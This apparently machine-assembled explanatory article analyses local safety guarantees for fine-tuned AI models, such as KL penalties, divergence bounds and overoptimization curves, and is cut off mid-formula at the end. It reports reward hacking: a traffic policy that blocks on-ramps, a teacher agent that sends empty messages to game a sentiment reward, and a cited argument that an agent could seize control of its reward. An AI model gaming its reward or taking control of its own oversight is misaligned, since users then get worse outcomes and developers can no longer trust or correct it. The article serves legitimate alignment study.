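# Safety guarantees that hold only locally, and what happens when a model moves outside them

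## What makes a safety guarantee local?

A local guarantee is a claim that a property holds for everything within a stated distance of a checked reference point, given stated assumptions. Many assurances about AI models take this form. Developers can examine only a small part of what a model might do. They test one version on a finite set of inputs, then train it further or release it to people who type things nobody tested. They usually apply the test results to the new situation because the new version behaves almost like the old one, or the new input looks almost like one that passed.

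Written out, the general form is:

If d(x, x₀) ≤ r, and assumptions A hold, then property P holds for x.

Here x₀ is the reference point, the thing that somebody checked. The distance d is a rule for measuring how far x is from x₀, r is the radius, and A is the list of assumptions. The region of validity contains every x that lies within r of x₀ and meets the assumptions in A. An assurance that leaves out one of these parts is hard to use. For example, "The new model is close to the one we tested" gives no radius and doesn't say how distance is measured. The choice of distance matters because two models can have nearly the same internal numbers and behave quite differently.

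Researchers apply this reasoning in four different spaces:

- **Output distributions.** A language model gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A developer who trains a chatbot to be more helpful may limit how far those probabilities drift from the tested version's, in the hope that rare harmful answers stay rare.
- **Inputs.** An image classifier labels a photograph as a stop sign. For some classifiers, a proof shows that the label cannot change while the total alteration to the pixels stays below a certain size, the certified radius.
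- **Weights.** These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. If a company trains a chatbot a little on its own documents, the weights move slightly, and the chatbot's habit of refusing dangerous requests may survive. The neighbourhood in which the model still behaves safely is its safety basin.
- **Activations.** These are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from them. Researchers fit it on examples and rely on it for activations that resemble those examples.

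### Why closeness helps

The mathematical reason is that a smooth curve looks straight from close up. *Taylor’s Theorem and the Accuracy of Linearization* (2025), a university course text, gives the exact statement for a function f near a point a:

f(a + h) = f(a) + f′(a)·h + ½·f″(c)·h², for some c between a and a + h.

The first two terms on the right are a straight-line estimate, which needs only the value and slope at a. The last term, called the remainder, is the error of that estimate. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size between a and a + h, the error is at most M·d²/2, where d is the size of h.

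If M = 2, the error is at most d², so someone who can accept an error of 0.01 can use the straight line out to d = 0.1. At d = 1, ten times as far away, the bound is 1, or 100 times larger. This example has all the parts of a local guarantee: a reference point (a), a radius (0.1), an assumption (that M = 2 limits the curvature), and a property (that the estimate is right to within 0.01).

The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, though. The function 2·sin(x) has a second derivative that never exceeds 2 in magnitude, and its straight-line estimate at zero is 2x. At x = 1, the estimate is 2 and the true value is about 1.68, so the error is about 0.32, while the bound allows up to 1.

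The permitted distance also depends on M, and according to the course text, we typically don't know much about M. If M were actually 200, the same tolerance of 0.01 would permit a distance of only 0.01. With a neural network, we usually have no value for M, so we know that the error shrinks with the square of the distance as we approach the reference point, but not how large it is at any given point.

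### How a model moves away from its reference point

Models move mostly because developers keep training them. Fine-tuning trains a model further, after it has learned from a large body of data, to adapt it to a task or a way of behaving. Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements of which responses are better and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) defines a reward model as one that gives each pair of prompt and response a single score for how well the response fits human preferences.

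That score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if developers simply maximize it, the policy (the model seen as a rule that gives probabilities to outputs) may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a reference policy, often the model before this stage of training. Lambert calls this the most popular way to restrain the optimization, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

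The penalty needs a measure of departure, and the standard choice is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, defines it as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. People often say "KL distance", but the order of the arguments matters. Take one model that answers "yes" to a question half the time and another that does so 1% of the time. With the first model in first place the divergence is 1.61 nats, and with the order reversed it is 0.64. KL divergence also obeys no triangle inequality, so one cannot simply add up the divergences of two successive updates to limit the divergence of the whole.

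### From KL divergence to the probability of harm

A developer wants to know how much more often the model will do something bad, and a number of nats is not very informative about that. The total variation distance is more useful. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. "The model gives a harmful answer" is an event, so if the total variation distance is 0.1, the probability of harmful answers has changed by at most ten percentage points.

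Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

Canonne reproduces a short proof of the inequality. Suppose P and Q give an event probabilities p and q. The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions equals the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². Recording only whether the event happened cannot increase KL divergence, so KL(P‖Q) is also at least 2(p − q)². Applying this bound to the event on which P and Q differ most, then rearranging, gives the inequality.

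Suppose a tested chatbot gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and fine-tuning moves it by a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality caps the change at 10 percentage points, so the new rate is at most 10.1%. This bound is loose because its derivation replaces x(1 − x) with ¼, which is a good approximation for events near even odds but a poor one for rare events, the usual concern of safety work. Computing the two-outcome KL divergence directly, with the new model as the first argument, lowers the cap to about 1.2%, which is still twelve times the tested model's rate.

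Once the KL divergence passes 2 nats, the inequality is uninformative, because its right-hand side exceeds 1 and no total variation distance can. Canonne calls the bound "totally and utterly useless" from there on. A language model can reach 2 nats through small changes, because divergence accumulates over the tokens, or word fragments, of a response. A thousand tokens at 0.002 nats each are enough. An alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, states that the total variation distance is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)), which always stays below 1 and so is never strictly vacuous. It gives 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.997 at 5 nats. But I doubt that any developer would be reassured to know that the probability of an event can change by at most 99.7 percentage points.

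### When the data change instead

KL divergence between two language models is averaged over a set of prompts that someone has to choose. A large update changes the model, whereas a distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to check a claim and the data the model receives in use, and it can happen while the model stays the same. For example, developers might test a chatbot on English questions, and its users might then write in Zulu. The weights haven't changed, so the KL divergence from the tested model is zero on every prompt, but the test results don't cover the Zulu conversations.

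Training can improve a model on the kind of input it was trained on while making it worse on other kinds. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to follow written directions through city streets. The models trained on absolute directions, such as north and east, and were then tested on left and right. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, improved results on absolute directions but reduced accuracy per step on left and right from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised that accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%. A developer who tested only absolute directions would have passed both models.

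### Proofs, approximations and regularities

Some claims about what happens near a reference point have much stronger support than others. Pinsker's inequality is a proved guarantee that holds without exception when its assumptions are met, and anyone can compute the bound it gives at a given divergence. Certified radii for classifiers are meant to meet the same standard.

Much of the reasoning about weights is weaker than this. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, note that people often interpret limits on KL divergence as preventing harmful deviation from a safe reference model, and they work out what this means for a small change Δθ in the weights. The loss of alignment, which they measure as the fall in the log-probability of desired responses, is

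½·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ + O(‖Δθ‖³).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output distribution changes when its weights move in each direction. The second term is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the step. It has no stated constant, so the formula is an approximation without an error bound, like the Taylor estimate with M unknown, and we can't use it to calculate a radius. Springer and colleagues write that treating F as fixed is valid only in a "vanishingly small neighborhood" of the starting weights.

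An empirical regularity rests on experiments rather than a theorem. Researchers change the weights of several models slightly, find that the models still refuse harmful requests, and expect the next model to do the same. This evidence can be good, and for large models it is often the only kind available, but how far it generalizes depends on which models, directions and step sizes the researchers tried. Some of the studies that Springer and colleagues review found cases where fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, weakened a model's refusals.

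### Three kinds of failure

A local guarantee can let its users down in three ways, which call for different repairs.

A large update or a shift in the data can move the system more than r from where it was checked, and the guarantee then no longer applies. This alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous, which would take separate evidence. The straight-line estimate of 2·sin(x) was still accurate enough for some purposes well outside its radius, and the reinforcement-learning model in the street experiment did better on the unfamiliar directions than it had before training. But the developer can no longer cite the old check unless the system returns to the region, and otherwise needs to check again at the new location.

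Harm can also occur inside the region, because the distance does not measure harm. KL divergence measures how much probabilities change, not what the outputs do in the world, so a new style of greeting may use up more of the allowance than a wrong drug dose. Averaging over contexts can also hide large changes. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which two policies agree everywhere except in one context, where they differ by a full nat. If that context comes up with probability p, the overall divergence is p nats. For a one-in-a-million prompt this is a millionth of a nat, well within any limit a developer would set, yet the model's behaviour on that prompt has changed drastically. Even a small distance can permit many harmful answers at scale, since a total variation distance of 0.001 leaves room for 1,000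 extra in a million conversations. The guarantee holds in all these cases, but it limits the wrong quantity. A distance that gives weight to the outcomes people fear would be a better fix than a smaller radius.

Finally, the bound may be vacuous, or an assumption may be false. Li and colleagues derive a classical error bound for trust regions, the sets of policies close enough to the current one for training estimates to be reliable. For a response of 4,096 tokens, with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence at each token, the bound limits the error in the estimated improvement to 1,677. The reward on this task cannot exceed 1, so the bound is correct but rules nothing out. By contrast, a conclusion that rests on a false assumption may look sharp and useful. Springer and colleagues assume for convenience that the starting model already matches the desired responses exactly, an idealization they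 acknowledge and say they can weaken. Real starting models have faults, and a fine-tuned model that stays close to a faulty one will tend to keep them. A developer who monitors only the distance between models will not notice either problem.

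## What does a KL penalty guarantee?

Developers who fine-tune a language model against a reward model usually maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, r(x) is the proxy reward for a response x, and β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given departure from π₀. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value, which in effect turns the penalty into a limit on divergence.

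Without the penalty, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(x) and substitute the result into J, which gives

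J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

The multiplying factor depends only on the proxy reward, so errors in that reward carry over to the optimal policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that if π₀ gives two outputs the same probability and the proxy ranks the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. The factor can be very large. Suppose β = 0.1, and a harmful type of response has a reference probability of one in a million but scores 1 point more than everything else because of a flaw in the reward model. Its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability becomes 2.2%. If the flaw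 adds 1.4 points instead, the probability becomes 55%.

We can therefore infer little about the rate of harm from β unless we also know how large the reward model's errors are. The divergence itself is more informative, because a developer can estimate it after training and its implications hold for any reward, whether or not training reached the optimum.

### The price of a rare event

Suppose the divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats. Let q be the probability of some bad event under π₀, and p its probability under the new policy. The two-outcome divergence from the proof of Pinsker's inequality cannot exceed K:

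p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

This is the tightest bound K alone can give, because some policy always reaches it exactly. That policy multiplies the probability of every bad response by p/q and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor.

For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, the left-hand side takes these values:

| New probability of the event | Divergence needed (nats) |
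|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 76% | 10 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

In the 10% row, for example, the first term is 0.1 × log(100,000) = 1.15 and the second is −0.09. The logarithm is large, but it is multiplied by the event's probability, which is only 0.1. At 0.1%, the event has become a thousand times more frequent, but the divergence has barely increased.

A KL budget still limits how likely a rare event can become. If the event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, a budget of 1.06 nats keeps it at or below 10%, while Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of only 73%. The event cannot become certain with any budget under 13.8 nats. Making the event rarer under the reference policy helps little. With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can reach 9.5%, and a one-in-a-trillion event 4.3%. Only a reference probability of exactly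 zero gives full protection, because any increase from zero makes the divergence infinite, but the usual output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero.

Divergence accumulates over tokens, so the budget has to cover the whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response accumulates 10 nats, which is enough for the 76% row. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copyright risk by keeping a model's output close to that of a safer model, enforces a total budget directly. It gives each token an equal share, and any unused part carries over to later tokens.

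The bound also applies only to the prompts on which the divergence was measured. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied the training penalty to prompts with a guardrail in the context and measured a small divergence. That result does not bound the change in unsafe answers during plain chat, where the guardrail is absent. Averaging safety loss instead of divergence does not help either. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can meet a limit on the average while getting much worse on a fraction of prompts.

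### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL budget limits how often a rare event happens, but not how much reward it brings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. It finds that the consequences for training depend on the tails of the distributions of V and X.

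Let F̄(x) be the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The quantity's distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·F̄(x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t, which means the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal and exponential distributions. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a few extreme days can account for much of the total.

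Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, some other distribution has a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. To prove this, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)), where F̄(t) is the reference distribution's probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

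Suppose the reward under the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that gets such rewards 0.1% of the time raises the mean by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference policy. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of 0.001%, the mean also rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead exceeds x with probability e^(−x), raising the mean by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least about 12 nats.

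This light-tailed case illustrates Theorem 2, under which a bounded divergence implies a bounded mean and the gain goes to zero with the divergence. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. Each token only extends the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can raise the probability of all high-reward texts by the same factor without any further divergence. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their utility gets no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

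Theorem 4 is more encouraging. If the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Optimizing the flawed proxy works in this case because a high proxy score remains evidence of high utility.

Kwa and colleagues examined which case real reward models fall into, using two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal for the Pythia model and were ambiguous for Starling. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about one-in-a-million responses, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24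 against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0257, which results from adding the average instead of subtracting it.) This suggests that the theorem's construction would not have worked on this reward model, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

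Another limit is that Theorem 3 proves only that bad low-divergence policies exist, not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues say that depends on the training dynamics. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context also has finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem's practical relevance therefore depends on whether the reward distribution looks heavy-tailed up to very large values.

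But the reassurance from Theorem 4 is also weak, because errors and utility are probably not independent. Text that exploits a reward model's quirks tends to be bad text. Kwa and colleagues show with a small example how dependence can break the result even when tails are light and the proxy is right on average. Let utility follow a standard normal distribution, and let the proxy be exact except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has a large normal error. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting utility as 0. Working through the tails gives 1, but either way utility stops growing no matter how hard one selects on the score. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why experiments find overoptimization even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

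Several proposals replace KL divergence with a measure that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. The LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions the most direct one, which is to cap the ratio π(x)/π₀(x) for every action. With a cap of 100, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of at most one in 10,000. According to the post, such a cap still yields positive utility when errors are heavy-tailed.

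Rényi divergence lies between the two. It averages a power of the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails, but not power laws such as the 1/x³ example. The paper's bound stays above a positive constant even as that limit shrinks to zero. It also applies only to the inflation of the proxy reward and doesn't guarantee anything about true utility.

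They then fine-tuned a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to ten. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because they set β to 1 throughout and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence.

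### A bound on the true reward

The guarantees so far concern the probability of an event or the size of the proxy reward. A developer would prefer a guarantee that the model has actually improved. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive such a bound in *Correlated Proxies*, but it depends on an assumption about how good the proxy is near the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely and the cars on the ramps never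 arrived. The correlation had held for ordinary driving, in which cars rarely stop and block a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy gets.

Their bound measures distance with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(μ‖μ₀) = Σ (μ(s,a) − μ₀(s,a))² / μ₀(s,a),

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy. An occupancy measure gives the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in each state s taking each action a. Let g be the gain in proxy reward and G the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

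G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r,

provided the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So g − r·G is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

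With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.436)/0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain shrinks as the divergence grows and reaches zero at about 5.3. The divergence can't be below 1 in this example, because Cauchy–Schwarz also implies that a proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 1. The bound therefore guarantees a true gain only for divergences between 1 and about 5.3, or between 1 and about 1.33 if r is 0.5.

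*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by working out the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the same example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.63 to 0.9, but the guarantee still reaches zero at about 5.3, so the range over which improvement is guaranteed is no wider.

A limit on chi-squared divergence constrains rare events much more tightly than the same limit on KL divergence. If chi-squared divergence is at most 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most about 0.1%. Raising it to 10% would require a divergence of about 10,000. In the power-law example, the policy that gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of around 100 million.

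The guarantee depends on r, which is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the true reward directly. Developers could estimate the correlation from a sample of outputs that people have judged carefully, but the sample can miss the outcomes that matter most. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary quality, whose variance is 1, and the true reward also includes a loss of 1,000 for a one-in-a-million catastrophe that the proxy ignores. The catastrophe adds about 1 to the variance of the true reward, which lowers the real correlation to 0.64, and the guarantee then runs out at a divergence of about 1.7. But a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain no catastrophe 99 times out of 100, and developers using such a sample would still estimate a correlation of about 0.9 and a limit of about 5.3.

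Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out political costs, an insulin controller whose proxy measures monetary cost instead of health, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot for which a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty strength (higher is better).

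| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

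Training without a penalty did badly in every task and disastrously in the insulin task. The standard KL penalty prevented the disaster there but gave no improvement over the reference policy, because it compares actions one state at a time. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference controller, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general lower bound on true reward.

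For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the chatbot column only compares chi-squared with KL. The difference of 0.13 is weak evidence for switching, because the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs. The choice between action and occupancy penalties should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where an early action changes what the agent sees later.

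The experiments look somewhat better than a real application would, for two reasons. First, choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which is hidden in practice. Second, occupancy divergence has no simple formula for these tasks, so a second neural network has to estimate it during training. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation trained this network too little, and that some policies visited states the reference policy had never reached. The theorem excludes such policies by assumption, and in those states the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training the estimator longer greatly reduced the problem, but the guarantee still depends on the estimate's accuracy.

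### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL penalty, often explained as a way of keeping a model close to something we trust, penalizes divergence from a reference policy that is typically trained to imitate people. If we trust anything here, it is the people being imitated. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can stay close to the imitator without staying close to those people.

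The simplest version of the problem arises because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose that people never take a certain action and that the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A fine-tuned policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take. Training on human data reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), whereas safety would need a small KL(policy ‖ people), which nothing in the training ensures.

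Their main theorem shows how a reinforcement learner could exploit this gap. It assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction over all computable models of the data. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so simpler models start with more weight. The imitator then reweights the models according to how well they have predicted people's actions.

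For every program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, such as the first action likely to send an email to the White House, and then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two programs. If the addition takes Δ bits, the imitator must assign the switch a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that makes the switch therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ·log 2 nats over all its remaining actions. With Δ = 20, the probability is about one in a million and the bound is 13.9 nats, by the same arithmetic as the last row of the table of rare events.

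The addition has to describe the utility function, the event, a number used in the search for a good policy, and a few fixed pieces of code. The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by using up simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They rely on earlier work, rather than a proof of their own, for the claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous. The argument there is that a capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of how people assign it.

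One experiment used Mixtral 8x7B both as the reference policy and to simulate a conversation. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a small classifier. The policy had a built-in hard limit on KL divergence instead of the penalty most developers use. The limit was a total of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens.

When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. This led the student to reply with an empty message, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's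 teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. When they lengthened the episodes but kept the total budget fixed, silences were about equally frequent under the smaller budget and more frequent under the larger one, even though the divergence per token was lower. This is a good reason to report divergence per episode as well as per token.

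The theorem doesn't directly describe trained networks, because its imitator is uncomputable and no language model weighs all possible programs. If the extra code took 100 bytes, the bound would be 555 nats, far above the budgets in the experiment, so the theorem alone would not have predicted failure at 20 nats. The agent found a behavior with a much smaller KL divergence because language models readily continue a repeated pattern. The agent also didn't use an unprecedented event. The proof requires the behavior to be simple because it is optimal, and Cohen and colleagues note that this was not why silence was simple.

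The mechanism does seem to carry over. An imitator that cannot rule out a behaviour gives it some probability, and a reinforcement learner can then make that behaviour dominant for a one-time KL penalty, which is small if the behaviour is simple. The Mixtral experiment demonstrates this with one model and one rather artificial reward. It is reasonable to worry that better agents would find more harmful patterns for a similar penalty, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

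Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, based on an imitator that can request help. The imitator keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one plausible model gives an action 1% and another gives it zero, the action gets zero. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator queries a person about what to do.

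If the true model of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people would. Any policy within a KL budget of this imitator is therefore also within that budget of the people, which an ordinary imitator does not guarantee. The designer can choose the plausibility threshold so that the true model stays in the set at all times with probability as close to 1 as they like. Requests for help also become rare, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, although the total number of requests could still grow without limit.

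Nobody can yet build this imitator at scale, because it needs the same impossible search over models. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. The result would still be a KL guarantee, so if people take a harmful action once in a million times, 1.06 nats is again enough to raise that rate to 10%.

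## What happens when a KL-penalized model is optimized hard?

Finding out when further training starts to do harm requires a true reward, and people would have to judge a very large number of responses to supply one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters choose the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices, and then optimized a language model against one of them. This optimization never used the gold model's scores, so those scores could serve as the true reward.

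The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold reward well:

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀).

R is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The gain peaks where its derivative, α − β·log d − β, is zero, which is at log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero at log d = α/β. If α/β = 3, the gain peaks at d = e², or a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and returns to zero at d = e³, or about 403 nats.

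The top of this curve is fairly flat. Whatever the constants, stopping at half the KL divergence of the peak loses 5% of the maximum gain, and stopping at double loses 8%. But the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With a ratio of 2.5 the peak is at 20 nats, and with 3.5 it is at 148. A developer who believed the ratio was 3.5 when it was 2.5 would stop at 148 nats, where the gain returns to zero.

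The curve is an empirical regularity, although a related curve for best-of-n sampling held well beyond the data used to choose it. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose its curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails close to the starting model, and developers who make only small updates can't rely on it.

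Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so gold reward peaked at a larger divergence. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to the reward model having to score responses unlike those it was trained on, where no one had checked its accuracy. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping.

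These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. With the penalty, training settled at an earlier point on the same curve, much as if it had been stopped early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to training settings. It is compatible with the chatbot results of Laidlaw and colleagues, since their unpenalized run could have gone past the peak. On this reading, a KL penalty sets a stopping point, and a developer needs something like the gold reward to know whether that point is a good one.

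A KL divergence that is safe with one training method isn't necessarily safe with another. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Some of the changes it makes to the model may increase the divergence without affecting either reward.

### How much divergence the data can support

The 2022 curve doesn't say how the best divergence depends on the amount of preference data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a relation for normally distributed rewards. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

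σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

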